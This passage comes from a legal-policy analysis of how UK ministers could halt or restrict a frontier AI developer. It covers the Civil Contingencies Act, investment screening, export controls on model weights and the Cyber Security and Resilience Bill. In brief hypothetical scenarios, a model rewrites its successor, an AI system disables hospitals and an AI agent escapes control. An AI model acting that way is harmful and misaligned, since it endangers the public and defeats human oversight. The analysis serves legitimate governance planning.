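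They also replied to Johnson that the 1984 Act had serious shortcomings, so its existence did not rule out using Part 2 of the 2004 Act. But Johnson's point had some support outside government, as the House of Lords Constitution Committee regarded the condition about existing laws as a "significant barrier" to using the 2004 Act.

The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, rejected the claim that ministers must pass a Bill if they have time. The Act's test is whether *existing* legislation would be good enough, and it does not mention laws that Parliament might pass. The committee concluded that the choice not to use the Act appeared to be political. It was "not convinced" that the Act was unusable, and suggested using it as a stop-gap while Parliament examined the Coronavirus Bill properly.

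In its June 2021 report, the Lords committee said that a legislature lends emergency powers to a government and should get them back as soon as possible. Its members thought that either the 2004 Act or a lockdown power in the Coronavirus Act could have given Parliament more control, according to a record of the Lords debate on the report (Parallel Parliament, *Covid-19 and the Use and Scrutiny of Emergency Powers*, 2022).

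The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reached no view on whether the 2004 Act would have been better overall, partly because health is the responsibility of the devolved governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, told the Inquiry that the Act would have prevented her government from responding flexibly. Johnson had come to favour a single approach for the whole UK and said that ministers "should have thought much harder about the legal basis". Like the MPs, the Inquiry thought the Act might be useful as a temporary measure at the start of a crisis.

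### The Dolan case

Lawyers also disagreed about whether the 1984 Act allowed a lockdown. The legal blog post *Civil Contingencies Act* (obiterj, 2020) cited the law professor Jeff King, who thought the regulations were lawful, and Robert Craig, who thought they went beyond the Act.

Simon Dolan, a businessman, and two other claimants took the question to court. They argued that the 1984 Act let ministers restrict people who might be infected, and that Parliament would have used much clearer words if it had meant to let ministers confine a healthy population to their homes. In July 2020, the High Court refused to let the case proceed. Ministers had repealed the original rules by the time the Court of Appeal considered the case, but the court agreed to decide this point because ministers were still making other rules under the same power.

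On 1 December 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had the power to impose lockdown under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. The Act allows restrictions on "persons, things or premises" in response to a threat to public health, and the judges saw no reason to limit those words to infected people. Parliament had added the power in 2008, after the SARS outbreak, so that ministers could deal with new diseases. The court did not allow the claimants' human rights arguments to go to a full hearing.

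The ruling confirmed that ministers had not needed the 2004 Act to impose a lockdown. But they could not have been sure of this in March, and the ruling came more than eight months after the rules took effect.

### Which explanation fits best?

Officials' legal doubts were genuine, since they recorded them before the decision. But those doubts were about the situation on 2 March, when the peak still seemed two months away. By 23 March the need was plainly urgent, so the Act's urgency condition can't explain why ministers still did not use the Act.

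Fear of judicial review is an even weaker explanation. It gave ministers a reason to prefer an Act of Parliament, which courts cannot quash, but they imposed the lockdown through regulations that courts could quash, and Dolan challenged them. Moosavian and colleagues suggest that ministers wanted to avoid the stronger human rights review that applies to emergency regulations. That is hard to reconcile with ministers' choice of the 1984 Act, because courts can also quash regulations made under that Act for breaching human rights.

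There is better evidence that ministers disliked frequent votes. Penny Mordaunt, another Cabinet Office minister, told MPs that the decision was legal and not political. But in a follow-up letter she listed the disadvantages of the 2004 Act: Parliament had to approve regulations within seven days and could amend them, a court might strike them down, and they had to be renewed every 30 days. The MPs' committee found it "troubling" that she had cited the Act's safeguards as reasons to avoid it. Matt Hancock, the health secretary in 2020, also told the Inquiry that any lockdown was likely to last longer than 30 days.

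Convenience was probably the main reason. Officials had a draft Bill that covered much of what they wanted, and ministers were already using the 1984 Act. Together, these could provide nearly all the powers they needed without the embarrassment of using the 2004 Act for the first time.

### Would ministers avoid the Act in an AI emergency?

No existing law would give ministers powers over AI comparable to those the 1984 Act gave them for the lockdown. That Act deals with infection and contamination that could harm human health. If people were using a model to design a pathogen, ministers might try to argue that restricting the model would prevent infection, but the Act would not help against a cyberattack. Johnson's reason for avoiding Part 2 would therefore be much weaker in an AI emergency.

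*Dolan* would also help ministers to some extent. The judges interpreted the 1984 Act's wide power broadly because Parliament had meant it for dangers it could not describe in advance, and a court might interpret what emergency regulations can contain in the same way. The ruling would help less with deciding whether an emergency is "about to occur", because the 1984 Act has no such condition.

The argument about foresight would be stronger than in 2020, because AISI has warned of the danger in its letter and the danger could grow over many months. Officials who followed the reasoning of March 2020 would tell ministers to start drafting a Bill now. If ministers did nothing and later used Part 2 to stop the London laboratory from automating its research, the company would quote what their predecessors said about COVID-19.

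A court would not have to accept that argument, because it would apply the Act's conditions rather than an earlier government's view of them. A flood is still urgent even if ministers neglected the river defences. Whether the government foresaw the emergency also matters less when an AI system is already disabling hospitals. Gove told the Inquiry that the 2004 Act was designed for events such as "a terrorist attack which paralyses national infrastructure", and an AI-driven attack on hospitals could have much the same effect.

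The political objections would remain. Using the Act for the first time against an AI laboratory that had harmed nobody would look more like an overreaction than using it against a virus that was already killing people.

### How quickly could Parliament pass an AI law?

For a danger that builds gradually, a fast-track Act is more likely than emergency regulations. The Coronavirus Act took six days from introduction to Royal Assent, and Parliament debated it on only three of them. But Argar said that officials had worked intensely on the drafting for about three and a half weeks, and they had the influenza Bill to start from. The government does not appear to have published a similar draft for AI.

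Parliament can legislate even faster. On Saturday 12 April 2025 it returned from its Easter break and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in one day, because ministers feared that the Chinese owner of British Steel would let its blast furnaces in Scunthorpe go cold. The Act lets ministers order a steel company to keep using its equipment in a specified way, and send in officials to run the plant if the company refuses.

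An AI Act could use a similar structure to let ministers halt a training run or require safety tests. It could also state that it covers foreign parent companies, although enforcing it abroad would be difficult. Ministers would do better to describe a class of developers than to name a single company, because a Bill that singles out a private company can go through a slower procedure that lets the company petition against it.

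How quickly Parliament could pass a Bill to halt AI research would depend on political agreement. The main parties supported the Coronavirus Bill, but an AI Bill would probably face opposition from developers, MPs worried about investment and perhaps the US government. The House of Lords could delay it if members thought the evidence was weak.

Even a few days' notice could also defeat the purpose, because model weights are far easier to move abroad than a blast furnace. The stop-gap that the MPs and the Inquiry proposed would help, because ministers could freeze the work under Part 2 on the first day and replace the regulations with an Act a week or two later. They would still have to satisfy the 2004 Act's conditions on the first day, so a general warning about automated research would probably not be enough.

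Publishing a draft Bill before a crisis would save time and let MPs find its faults. In a report covered by the Law Gazette in 2022, the MPs' committee said that the influenza Bill was never public and that Parliament never examined it. The committee wanted the government to prepare emergency legislation in advance and let Parliament do so. The Lords committee had made a similar request, and ministers replied in the *Government response to the Lords Constitution Committee's report on COVID-19* that they would "always endeavour" to provide such opportunities.

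In response to the Inquiry, the government agreed in March 2026 that its five-yearly review of the 2004 Act would consider whether to adjust the safeguards on emergency powers for pandemics and other crises that affect the whole country (UK Government, 2026). The review is due before Parliament by March 2027, and the government has promised to revisit its guidance on Part 2 afterwards. It could then settle whether officials should still advise against using the Act whenever there is time to pass a Bill.

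## Can UK investment screening reach research when nothing is being sold?

UK investment screening usually cannot reach research when nothing is being sold. The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* lets ministers give a company binding orders without waiting for an emergency, but only if somebody has gained control of a business or an asset, or is about to. That doesn't happen when a developer trains its own models with its own staff. If the developer takes on a large investor, licenses its model weights or changes owners, ministers may be able to impose conditions that last for years.

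### What counts as gaining control?

The Act calls a gain of control a "trigger event". A person gains control of a company if:

- their shareholding rises above 25% or 50%, or reaches 75%;
- their share of the votes crosses one of the same thresholds;
- they acquire votes that let them pass or block any class of resolution on how the company is run;
- they become able to influence the company's policy materially, and could not do so before.

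An investor can gain material influence over a company with a shareholding of 15% or even less, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's *National Security and Investment Act 2021*. The company can be foreign if it operates in the UK or supplies customers there. Buying a third of the London laboratory's American parent would therefore be a trigger event, even if the deal were signed in California.

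The Act also covers control of assets, which include land, physical property, and "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value, such as trade secrets, source code, algorithms and software. It doesn't mention model weights, but they almost certainly qualify as valuable information if people use them for work in the UK. The London laboratory's weights could qualify even if they were stored on a server in Iowa, because its researchers use them from London.

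A person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right or interest that lets them use it, or direct its use, more than they could before. They don't have to buy the whole asset, or buy it at all. According to the official notes on Part 1 of the Act, a part-share can be enough, and ministers have treated a licence in the same way.

### Notification and call-in

Buyers must notify the government before they cross one of the share or voting thresholds in a company that does specified work in the UK in any of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. A deal that needs approval but goes ahead without it is void. Imperial College London's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* explains that investors who gain only material influence and people who acquire assets do not have to notify, but can do so voluntarily.

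The AI definition dates from 2021 and covers AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, and for cyber security. In March 2026 the UK government promised in *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026) to refocus it on companies that create or modify AI systems. Most companies that only use AI would no longer be covered. The draft definition also included development that creates or improves AI capabilities, which describes frontier research well. Ministers intended to put the new regulations before Parliament in 2026. White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026) noted after the Act's annual report came out in July that the timetable was still unconfirmed.

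The new definition would change who has to notify, but not which deals ministers can examine. They can call in any trigger event, notified or not, if they reasonably suspect that it may create a risk to national security. If the deal is complete, they must call it in within six months of learning of it and within five years of its completion. They then have 30 working days to assess it and can take another 45, or longer if the acquirer agrees.

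The government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026 and called in 60 deals, according to White & Case. Bristows' *NSIA report no 5* counts six deals among the 60 that nobody had notified, while White & Case counts four. Nine cases ended in a final order, and only one order blocked a deal. AI was the fifth most common sector for call-ins in the previous year, according to Mondaq's *Developing trends from the latest annual report*.

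### Orders and penalties

During the assessment, a minister can make an interim order to stop anyone from undermining it, for example by merging two research teams or copying confidential files. The minister could use the order to stop a training run only if continuing the run would make the assessment or a later order less effective, not merely because the run was dangerous.

A final order can go much further. According to *Part 2 Remedies*, it can require people to do or not do "particular things", and can appoint someone to supervise or carry out the company's activities. Read alone, those words would allow both a halt order and a direction. But the minister must first be satisfied that there is a trigger event, that a risk to national security has arisen or would arise from it, and that the order is necessary and proportionate to deal with that risk.

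An order can also control what British people and UK residents do abroad, and what companies do abroad if they are British or do business in the UK. This is a clear advantage over emergency regulations, because ministers could give orders to the London laboratory's American parent if the parent itself did business in the UK. The parent might argue that only its subsidiary does business there.

Anyone who disobeys an order without a reasonable excuse can go to prison for up to five years, according to the official notes on enforcement of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*. The maximum under emergency regulations is three months. Instead of prosecuting, the minister can fine a business up to 5% of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher. Section 41 of the Act adds a daily penalty of up to 0.1% of turnover or £200,000. A company with a turnover of £20 billion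 could face a fine of £1 billion, plus £20 million for each day it refused to comply. The minister can also ask a court for an injunction.

### The Manchester licence

The first deal that ministers blocked under the Act involved university research. The University of Manchester had agreed to license its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision-sensing technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, which wanted to develop, make and sell products based on it. Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022) reports that the licence, as an asset deal, did not require notification but was notified voluntarily.

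On 20 July 2022 the business secretary prohibited the licence, in an order that took effect at 4.30 that afternoon. The UK government's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) explained that the technology had both civilian and military uses, and that the danger would come from transferring it to the Chinese company.

The order continued to bind the university after the deal had failed. In January 2023 the minister clarified the university's obligations regarding its employees and allowed it to share the technology in certain circumstances with the government's agreement, according to the UK government's *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023). The case is a useful precedent for model weights because it shows that a licence can be a trigger event and that an order can restrict the owner as well as the buyer. But the published notices describe limits on passing the technology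 to others and do not mention any on the university's own research.

### The Newport factory

Nexperia, the Dutch chipmaker in which the Dutch government later intervened, bought the remaining 86% of Newport Wafer Fab in South Wales on 5 July 2021. The Act was not yet in force, but it allows ministers to review deals made since 12 November 2020, and they called this one in on 25 May 2022. After repeated extensions of the review, described in Linklaters' *Newport Wafer Fab*, the business secretary ordered Nexperia on 16 November 2022 to sell at least 86% of the company.

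One of the reasons concerned research that had not happened yet. The UK government's *Publication of notice of Final Order* (2022) referred to know-how that could result if the site resumed work on compound semiconductors, which are made from two or more elements and have military uses. Ministers can therefore consider what a company might develop in future. However, they were worried about who would control the results.

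Nexperia (2022) objected that two earlier security reviews had cleared the purchase. It began a court challenge, but no court appears to have ruled on the order before Nexperia sold the factory to the American company Vishay. Ministers also used a final order to approve that sale, which took effect on 29 February 2024, according to the UK government's *Acquisition of Neptune 6 Ltd by Siliconix Inc* (2024).

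The main court ruling on the Act concerns Upp, a broadband company. Ministers ordered its owner, LetterOne, to sell it because they feared LetterOne's Russian owners could use it for spying or sabotage. In November 2024 the High Court rejected LetterOne's challenge, giving considerable weight to ministers' judgement about national security. The law firm Michelmores titled its article on the case *The difficulty or near impossibility of challenging final orders*.

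### Has an order ever set conditions on research?

None of the orders listed in the UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), last updated in April 2026, appears to concern a developer of general-purpose AI models. The nearest example is in quantum computing.

In September 2025 ministers let the American company IonQ buy Oxford Ionics on two conditions. The companies must keep Oxford Ionics' science and engineering work in the UK, along with the staff and equipment it needs. They must also host current and future generations of its quantum hardware in the UK, so that the government can have it independently assessed. The UK government's *Acquisition of Oxford Ionics Limited by IonQ Inc* (2025) links the risk to Oxford Ionics' leading role in the technology.

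Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) calls this sort of condition "capability preservation". The condition applies to research, and a similar order could require an AI laboratory to give AISI access to each new model. But it is meant to keep research going in Britain, and nobody has yet used the Act to slow research down.

### Research by an unchanged owner

Suppose the London laboratory has had the same owner since 2019, and ministers want to stop its training run. They cannot use the Act, because nobody has gained control of anything.

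A court is very unlikely to accept an argument from ministers that a laboratory "acquires" an asset when it trains a model, even though it then owns weights that did not exist before. If making something counted as acquiring it, every business that wrote a piece of software would cause a trigger event, and Parliament is very unlikely to have intended that in a law about investment. Ministers could point out that a trigger event does not always need a sale, because one order on the government's list concerned a company that gained control of a grid battery when the energy regulator granted it a licence. But that company received a right from somebody else, which a laboratory training its own model does not.

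### What could supply a trigger event?

| What happens at the London laboratory | Trigger event? | Compulsory notification? |
|---|---|---|
| An investor buys 30% of the UK company | Yes | Yes, if the company's work fits the AI definition |
| An investor buys 10% and a seat on the board | Only if this gives material influence | No |
| The parent moves the UK company to another of its subsidiaries | Probably | Yes at present, if the work fits the definition |
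| The laboratory licenses its weights to another business | Yes, if the licensee can use them more than before | No |
| The laboratory transfers its weights to its parent | Arguable | No |

Developers raise money often, so funding rounds are the most likely source of trigger events. Even a small stake can be enough. For example, ministers have made a final order about a 12.93% holding in Paragraf, which makes graphene electronics. Investors who coordinate their votes can also cause a trigger event together. In an example from the official notes, the Act treats three such shareholders with 20% each as holding 60%. But ten unconnected investors who each bought 3% and gained no influence would not cause a trigger event, and neither would an existing shareholder who went from 30% to 45%.

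UK investment screening can cover internal reorganisations even when the ultimate owner stays the same. The government plans to stop requiring notification of some of them, according to Dechert, but ministers might still be able to call them in for review.

A transfer of weights to the parent is harder to classify. The Act can treat a parent company as already holding what its subsidiaries hold, so the parent could argue that it has gained nothing. Ministers could reply that engineers in California can now alter or copy the model without asking the London subsidiary. Export controls on sending the weights abroad are a separate matter.

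### Does the danger come from the deal?

The risk must also come from the trigger event, which is harder to show than the event itself because in most of these cases the dangerous research would have gone ahead anyway. For example, if the parent company moved the laboratory from one subsidiary to another in January and the model began rewriting its successor in March, the change of shareholder would not have caused the danger.

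A funding round gives ministers a better argument, because the money may pay for the chips needed for the next training run. The company would answer that the trigger event is the investor's new control, not the payment, and that another investor's money would have bought the same chips. The company's reading fits the Act better. Ministers would have a stronger case if the investor had used its new influence to make the company automate its research sooner.

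The Act does not define national security, so ministers could argue that an uncontrollable model threatens it even if everyone involved is friendly. Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Government publishes updated guidance* summarises risk factors that include harm to critical national infrastructure and the danger of helping hostile actors build new capabilities. Allied or British ownership does not rule out intervention either, and British investors accounted for five of the nine final orders in 2025–26, according to White & Case.

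Ministers would have the most control over research if somebody bought the laboratory. Suppose the buyer planned to put its own AI model in charge of the laboratory's experiments. Ministers could approve the purchase on condition that people reviewed every change to the training code, that AISI tested each new model, and that training stopped if a model failed its test. These conditions would address a danger created by the purchase, and a supervisor could check that the company complied.

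The order could remain in force for years, and ministers could vary it. But a court would probably not let them use an old order to deal with a danger unrelated to the original deal. Ministers would do better to include a broad condition at the start, such as a duty to seek approval before any training run above a set size.

### DeepMind

Ministers cannot call in Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind because it happened more than six years before the earliest deals the power covers. Google's continued ownership is not a new trigger event, even if DeepMind's models have become much more powerful.

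DeepMind's merger with Google Brain in April 2023 is recent enough to screen, but whether the government can do so depends on the merger's legal form. If Google only told two groups of employees to report to the same managers, nobody acquired a right or interest, so there was no trigger event. If it moved shares in DeepMind's UK company between subsidiaries, or gave one subsidiary new rights to another's code, there may have been one. Google has not published enough detail for outsiders to tell.

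The time limits are also a problem. The five-year limit runs until April 2028, but ministers have only six months from the day they learn of a trigger event. Google announced the merger publicly, so it would argue that the six months ended in autumn 2023. Ministers could reply that they knew about the merger but not about a particular transfer of shares or code. If Google had made a transfer without the approval it needed, the transfer would be void and the five-year limit would not apply, but the six-month limit still would.

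Ministers could send Google an information notice asking who owned DeepMind's code before and after the merger, and they can do this before calling in a deal. The notice would have to serve their functions under the Act, so they could not use the question as a pretext to collect Gemini's safety tests.

Even if ministers found a trigger event in time, they would have to connect it to the danger they feared. They could argue that the merger combined two leading research groups and led to more capable models than either would have built alone. But Google owned both groups before the merger, and a court would probably attribute any danger from an unreleased Gemini model in late 2026 to research done since the merger.

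A future deal would give ministers a better opportunity to intervene. If Google licensed Gemini's weights to another company, ministers could call in the licence and attach conditions. Google could then abandon the deal. An order like Manchester's might still restrict whom Google shared the weights with, but Google could go on training the model.

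## Can the UK stop model weights or know-how from leaving the country?

UK ministers could ban a developer from sending its model weights, training code or know-how abroad, and the ban could take effect within days. So far they do not appear to have put any of these on the list of technology that needs an export licence. A ban would still let a London laboratory continue any research it could do entirely in Britain.

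### What the Export Control Act allows

The *Export Control Act 2002* lets a secretary of state make "control orders", which can prohibit an activity or require a licence for it. An order can cover:

- exports of physical goods, such as chips and hard drives;
- transfers of technology by any means, including email, file sharing and conversation;
- technical assistance, meaning services provided outside the UK that help people develop, produce or use goods or technology;
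- trade in goods, including arranging deals for others.

The power over transfers is the most useful against a developer. Sending technology abroad electronically, or giving somebody abroad access to it, is an intangible transfer because no object crosses the border. The Act defines technology as information that people can use to make or operate goods or software, or for an activity "of any other kind whatsoever". Weights, training code and faster training methods all fit this definition easily.

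A lasting order must normally carry out an international obligation or cover something in the Act's schedule. The schedule includes military technology, and any technology whose transfer or use could harm the national security of the UK or a friendly state, destabilise a region, help somebody build weapons of mass destruction, or facilitate terrorism, serious crime or human rights abuses. The minister decides whether a technology could have one of these consequences, and indirect consequences count. This case would be easy to make for a model that can break into computer networks, but harder for one whose only unusual ability is AI research, because the danger would come from whatever it helped to build.

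Section 6 avoids this difficulty by letting a minister control any technology, whether or not it fits the schedule, if the order expires within 12 months. The minister makes the order first and then puts it before Parliament, and it lapses after 40 days unless both Houses approve it. Long parliamentary breaks don't count towards the 40 days. An ordinary control order stays in force unless either House votes to annul it.

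The Act sets no minimum delay before an order takes effect. By convention, ministers allow at least 21 days before ordinary regulations take effect, but they can allow less time in urgent cases. Routine changes take about four weeks. For example, the government put its latest amendments before Parliament on 3 November 2026, to take effect on 1 December, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

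Unlike emergency regulations, a control order doesn't depend on an emergency, and breaking one can carry up to ten years in prison.

### Are model weights on the list?

*The Export Control Order 2008* is the main order in force. It contains the UK's military list and a short national list of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. A 2009 EU regulation that Britain kept after Brexit contains a much longer dual-use list. The government combines all three lists in the *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025).

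No entry appears to name model weights, training code or AI research methods. *AI and Intellectual Property*, from the barristers' chambers 3PB, says the treatment of algorithms and model weights is evolving and that regulators decide it case by case.

The list's definitions make it hard to apply existing entries to a general-purpose model. The Act defines technology very broadly, but the list defines it as only specific information needed to develop, produce or use goods or software. Many entries narrow this further to information "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that makes an item controlled. Training code that runs on a listed chip probably doesn't qualify, because it isn't what makes the chip fast. The dual-use list also includes software specially designed to create or deliver certain hacking tools, which might cover a model built specifically for hacking but probably not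 one that learned to hack as part of its general training.

Recent additions have mostly concerned hardware. On 16 December 2025 the government moved advanced chips, computers containing them and quantum computers from the national list to the main dual-use list, according to *NTE 2025/30* (2025) from the Export Control Joint Unit, which handles export licences. The unit also announced new entries for several kinds of chipmaking equipment. The controls cover some know-how too, including how to make chips with the most advanced type of transistor. A London team that designed AI chips might therefore need a licence to share its work abroad, even if the people training models did not.

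The government does not appear to have proposed an AI entry in 2025 or 2026. The introduction to its notice on the December 2026 changes does not mention AI, and neither do the titles in its collection of *Notices to exporters*.

Other countries have adopted or proposed export controls on AI itself. The United States placed the weights of certain advanced models under export control in January 2025 but removed the entry in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It had never enforced the underlying rule. In October 2026 China proposed restricting or banning exports of 23 AI technologies, including some large models and tools for generating malicious code, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

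### End-use controls on unlisted technology

An exporter can need a licence for an unlisted item because of how it may be used. *Export controls applying to academic research*, the official guidance for universities, says researchers may need one if they know or suspect that the recipient intends to use the technology for weapons of mass destruction, or if the government has told them so. Other end-use controls cover military use in certain countries under arms embargoes. Since 13 May 2026, the government has also been able to require a licence if it sees a risk that an item will reach a sanctioned country such as Russia, according to Mondaq's *UK Introduces Sanctions End‑Use Controls* (2026).

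These controls would help if the London laboratory were about to send its weights to a suspicious customer. They are poorly suited to a transfer to its parent company, because the United States is not under a British arms embargo and the parent's engineers are not trying to build weapons. A model's ability to help make a pathogen would not by itself show that the recipient intended to make one.

Enforcement is also harder for intangible transfers, because weights sent over the internet don't pass through customs. According to Mondaq, officials detain suspicious goods at the border until the exporter obtains a licence or agrees not to send them.

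### Exemptions for basic research and public information

Even if ministers listed an AI technology, the current rules would exempt basic scientific research on it, meaning experimental or theoretical work done solely to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles, with no specific practical aim. The university guidance says that work is more likely to qualify if it is at an early stage of development or intended only for a peer-reviewed journal. A study of why neural networks generalise might qualify, but a project to make a company's next model train faster would not, because it has a practical aim.

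The exemption for public information applies to technology that anyone can obtain and pass on with no restriction except copyright. It would normally cover model weights that a developer has already released for anyone to download, but it would not cover weights that people can obtain only with the developer's permission. Planning to publish technology does not make it exempt, so a researcher would need a licence to send listed technology to a reviewer abroad before publication.

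Neither exemption applies to a transfer covered by the controls on weapons of mass destruction, according to the University of Warwick's *Activities Subject to Export Control*.

### Section 8 and scientific communication

These exemptions are part of the current rules, so ministers could leave them out of a new order. They could not leave out section 8 of the Act, which limits every control order, including one that lasts only 12 months. It prevents a minister from prohibiting or regulating three activities unless the interference is "necessary (and no more than is necessary)":

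- communicating information in the ordinary course of scientific research;
- making information generally available to the public;
- communicating information that is already generally available.

Because the section mentions regulating as well as prohibiting, a licence requirement needs justification too.

Universities UK, which represents the heads of British universities, had pressed for this sort of protection. It wanted the bill to refer directly to routine academic activity, according to a New Scientist report reposted by Information Security News. The group's spokesman feared the government could gain a right to review scientific papers before publication.

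However, the section does not mention universities, and the Act does not define scientific research. The London laboratory could argue that its staff's daily discussions of experiments with colleagues in California are the ordinary course of research in a modern company. Ministers would have a good reply if they wanted to control only complete sets of weights, because handing over a finished commercial model looks more like delivering a product than reporting a finding. The reply would be weaker for a conversation about why an experiment had failed, which is much closer to what Parliament wanted to protect.

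Even if section 8 protected the exchange, ministers could still restrict it where necessary. An order covering the weights of one dangerous model and the code needed to reproduce it would be easier to defend than a ban on all technical discussion between London and California. A complete ban would probably go further than necessary if ministers could deal with the danger by licensing the transfer on condition that AISI tested the model first.

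The minister decides what is necessary in the circumstances at the time of making the order, and must consider both the reasons for the control and the need to respect the freedom. A court would probably give this judgement considerable weight, but could intervene if the minister had ignored either consideration. An order made in 2003 stated that the minister had regard "to the matters specified in section 8", according to vLex's *Export of Goods, Transfer of Technology and Provision of Technical Assistance (Control)* (2003). This statement would be of little use in court without a record of the minister's reasoning. No court appears to have ruled on how the section applies.

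Section 8 applies when ministers make an order, not when officials later decide on individual licences. If officials refused a London researcher a licence, the researcher would therefore have to challenge the refusal on other grounds, such as human rights law. The company also could not defeat the order simply by showing that the danger had since declined, although it could press ministers to revoke the order.

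### From London to California

Suppose ministers have listed the weights and training code of the London laboratory's unreleased model. A researcher in London uploads the weights to the parent company's servers in Oregon, and colleagues in California use them. Official guidance, *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, focuses mainly on where people are rather than where the servers are.

| Step | Licence needed? | Why |
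|---|---|---|
| The researcher gives the weights to an American colleague in the London office | No | Both people are in the UK, and nationality does not matter |
| The researcher uploads the weights to Oregon, and only people in the UK can open them | No | The server's location does not make the upload a transfer |
| The researcher uploads them to a server to which somebody in California controls access | Yes | The guidance treats this as a transfer to that person |
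| A colleague in California downloads the weights | Yes | The colleague receives them outside the UK |
| The London researcher opens them during a business trip to California | Yes | This counts even if nobody else sees them |
| The researcher reads out the training code on a video call to California | Yes | Reading out a controlled document is a transfer |
| A colleague in California types questions to the model and sees only its answers | Unclear | The colleague uses the weights without receiving them |

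A download by staff abroad therefore counts as a transfer, even if they work for the same corporate group and the file is encrypted. The company should obtain the licence before it gives them access. The upload alone would often require a licence, because an American parent usually controls access to its own servers.

The case in the last row could matter a great deal for automated research. If colleagues in California could tell the model to write code and run experiments while the weights stayed in London, they would get much of the benefit of having the weights without downloading them. To prevent this, ministers would need to write an order that clearly covered remote use.

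The company could apply for a standard individual licence, which usually lasts two years, or an open individual licence, which can cover repeated transfers and usually lasts five. Some exporters need only register for an open general licence, which the government publishes in advance. In June 2026 the government merged two of these general licences into a new one for dual-use items, according to the National Law Review (2026). One of the two had covered the United States. If ministers listed model weights without excluding them from such licences, the company might be able to send the weights to California without individual approval.

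Export controls have a bigger gap if the weights are created abroad, as the London laboratory's mostly are. California staff who already have access to the American computers could use the new weights as soon as training ended, without anyone in Britain sending them anything. Controlling training code and research methods might then do more than controlling weights, because the London staff contribute the code and methods.

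### Splitting a joint research programme

If officials refused a licence, the London team could no longer send California its improvements to the model. Both teams could continue from the last version they shared. The London team could test the model, change it and use it to design experiments, as long as it did the work in Britain. The California team would have to rediscover whatever London learned next or do without it. The two versions would gradually diverge, and the company might end up running two research programmes instead of one.

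This could slow the company down considerably, but it would not stop its research, because the Act lets ministers control transfers, and a researcher who trains a model on a computer in the same building transfers nothing. Ministers can control a transfer between two people in Britain only if there is reason to believe that somebody may use the technology abroad. They can also require companies to keep records and supply information. Officials could use these to find out which people abroad have access to a model, but not whether the model is safe.

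An export ban would come closest to halting research if it stopped the London team from using computers in America. The current guidance allows uploads that only people in Britain can open, but the Act lets ministers control transfers to a "place" outside the UK as well as to a person. A new order could therefore forbid even those uploads. London researchers without enough chips in Britain would have to shrink or postpone their experiments. The company would argue that the ban went further than necessary if nobody abroad could read the files.

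Ministers would find it harder to control what people remember. An engineer who moves to California takes years of experience with them, and the Act contains no power to stop anyone from leaving the country. Controls on technical assistance must be connected with a control on exports or transfers. They can apply to British citizens and companies abroad, but not to a French engineer who leaves the London laboratory and is no longer acting under a British company's control. Even for British engineers, it would be very hard to prove which parts of their advice came from listed technology.

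### The EU's dual-use Regulation

The equivalent EU law is Regulation 2021/821, which requires a licence to send listed dual-use items outside the EU. SCL's *Cloud Computing* explains that its definition of export includes sending software or technology electronically. National authorities issue the licences, while the Commission updates the common list to reflect commitments that member states have accepted. Parliament and the Council each have at least two months to object, so updating the list is a slow way to respond to an emergency. The update that took effect on 20 November 2026 extended the controls on data-centre chips, but the additions described in the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) do not include model weights. A standing authorisation covers many exports to the UK and the United States.

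A member state can act faster on its own. Article 9 lets it restrict exports of unlisted dual-use items for reasons of public security or human rights, and France used this power in 2024 for quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. France could require the Paris company to get a licence before sending its weights to California. Most transfers within the EU need no licence, so the company might send the weights to a German subsidiary first. Article 10 would let Germany require a licence for the onward export if France had listed the weights and German officials told the subsidiary that the weights' intended use could threaten public security or human rights. Like the British Act, the Regulation would not stop the Paris company from continuing to train the model in France.

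## What would the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill add?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers give binding orders, in secret if necessary, to large data centres and essential services when a cyber threat endangers national security. In some circumstances they could use such an order to stop a training run in Britain. The Bill would also let the government investigate incidents in which somebody loses control of an AI agent. Ministers rejected proposals for an explicit power to shut down AI systems.

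The Bill updates the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, which have set cyber security rules for services such as energy, water and health since 2018. The government introduced it on 12 November 2025 and MPs first passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Lords gave it a third reading on 2 November, and the Commons debated it again later that month. The government has promised a further amendment. Both Houses must agree on the same text before the Bill can become law, and they had not done so by 30 November, when Burnham promised to pass it.

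### Directions for national security

The UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities*, updated in March 2026, sets out two conditions for giving a direction. A secretary of state must consider that a "security or operational compromise" of a relevant computer system, or the threat of one, creates a risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary and proportionate. The power was in clause 43 when the government introduced the Bill, but the number has probably changed because the Lords have added new clauses.

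The government describes the power as being for "imminent or live threats", but the bill's conditions require only a threat. Ministers might therefore be able to act earlier than under the Civil Contingencies Act, which requires an emergency that is at least "about to occur". Unlike emergency regulations under that Act, a direction would not lapse after 30 days.

A direction can require an organisation to do or stop doing something within a set time. In the government's example, a hostile state's hackers are hiding in an essential service's network, and ministers order the operator to find and remove them. The same wording would also cover an order to disconnect a group of servers.

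In February 2026 a Commons committee debated whether clause 43 should expressly cover disabling hardware or software. It probably doesn't need to, because switching off a machine is plainly something a person can be told to do, but express words would give a company less room to argue in court. The government later used such words in a related clause on suppliers, which mentions "removing, disabling or modifying" goods or facilities. A company ordered to disable its systems under clause 43 might cite that difference to argue that the clause doesn't allow such an order.

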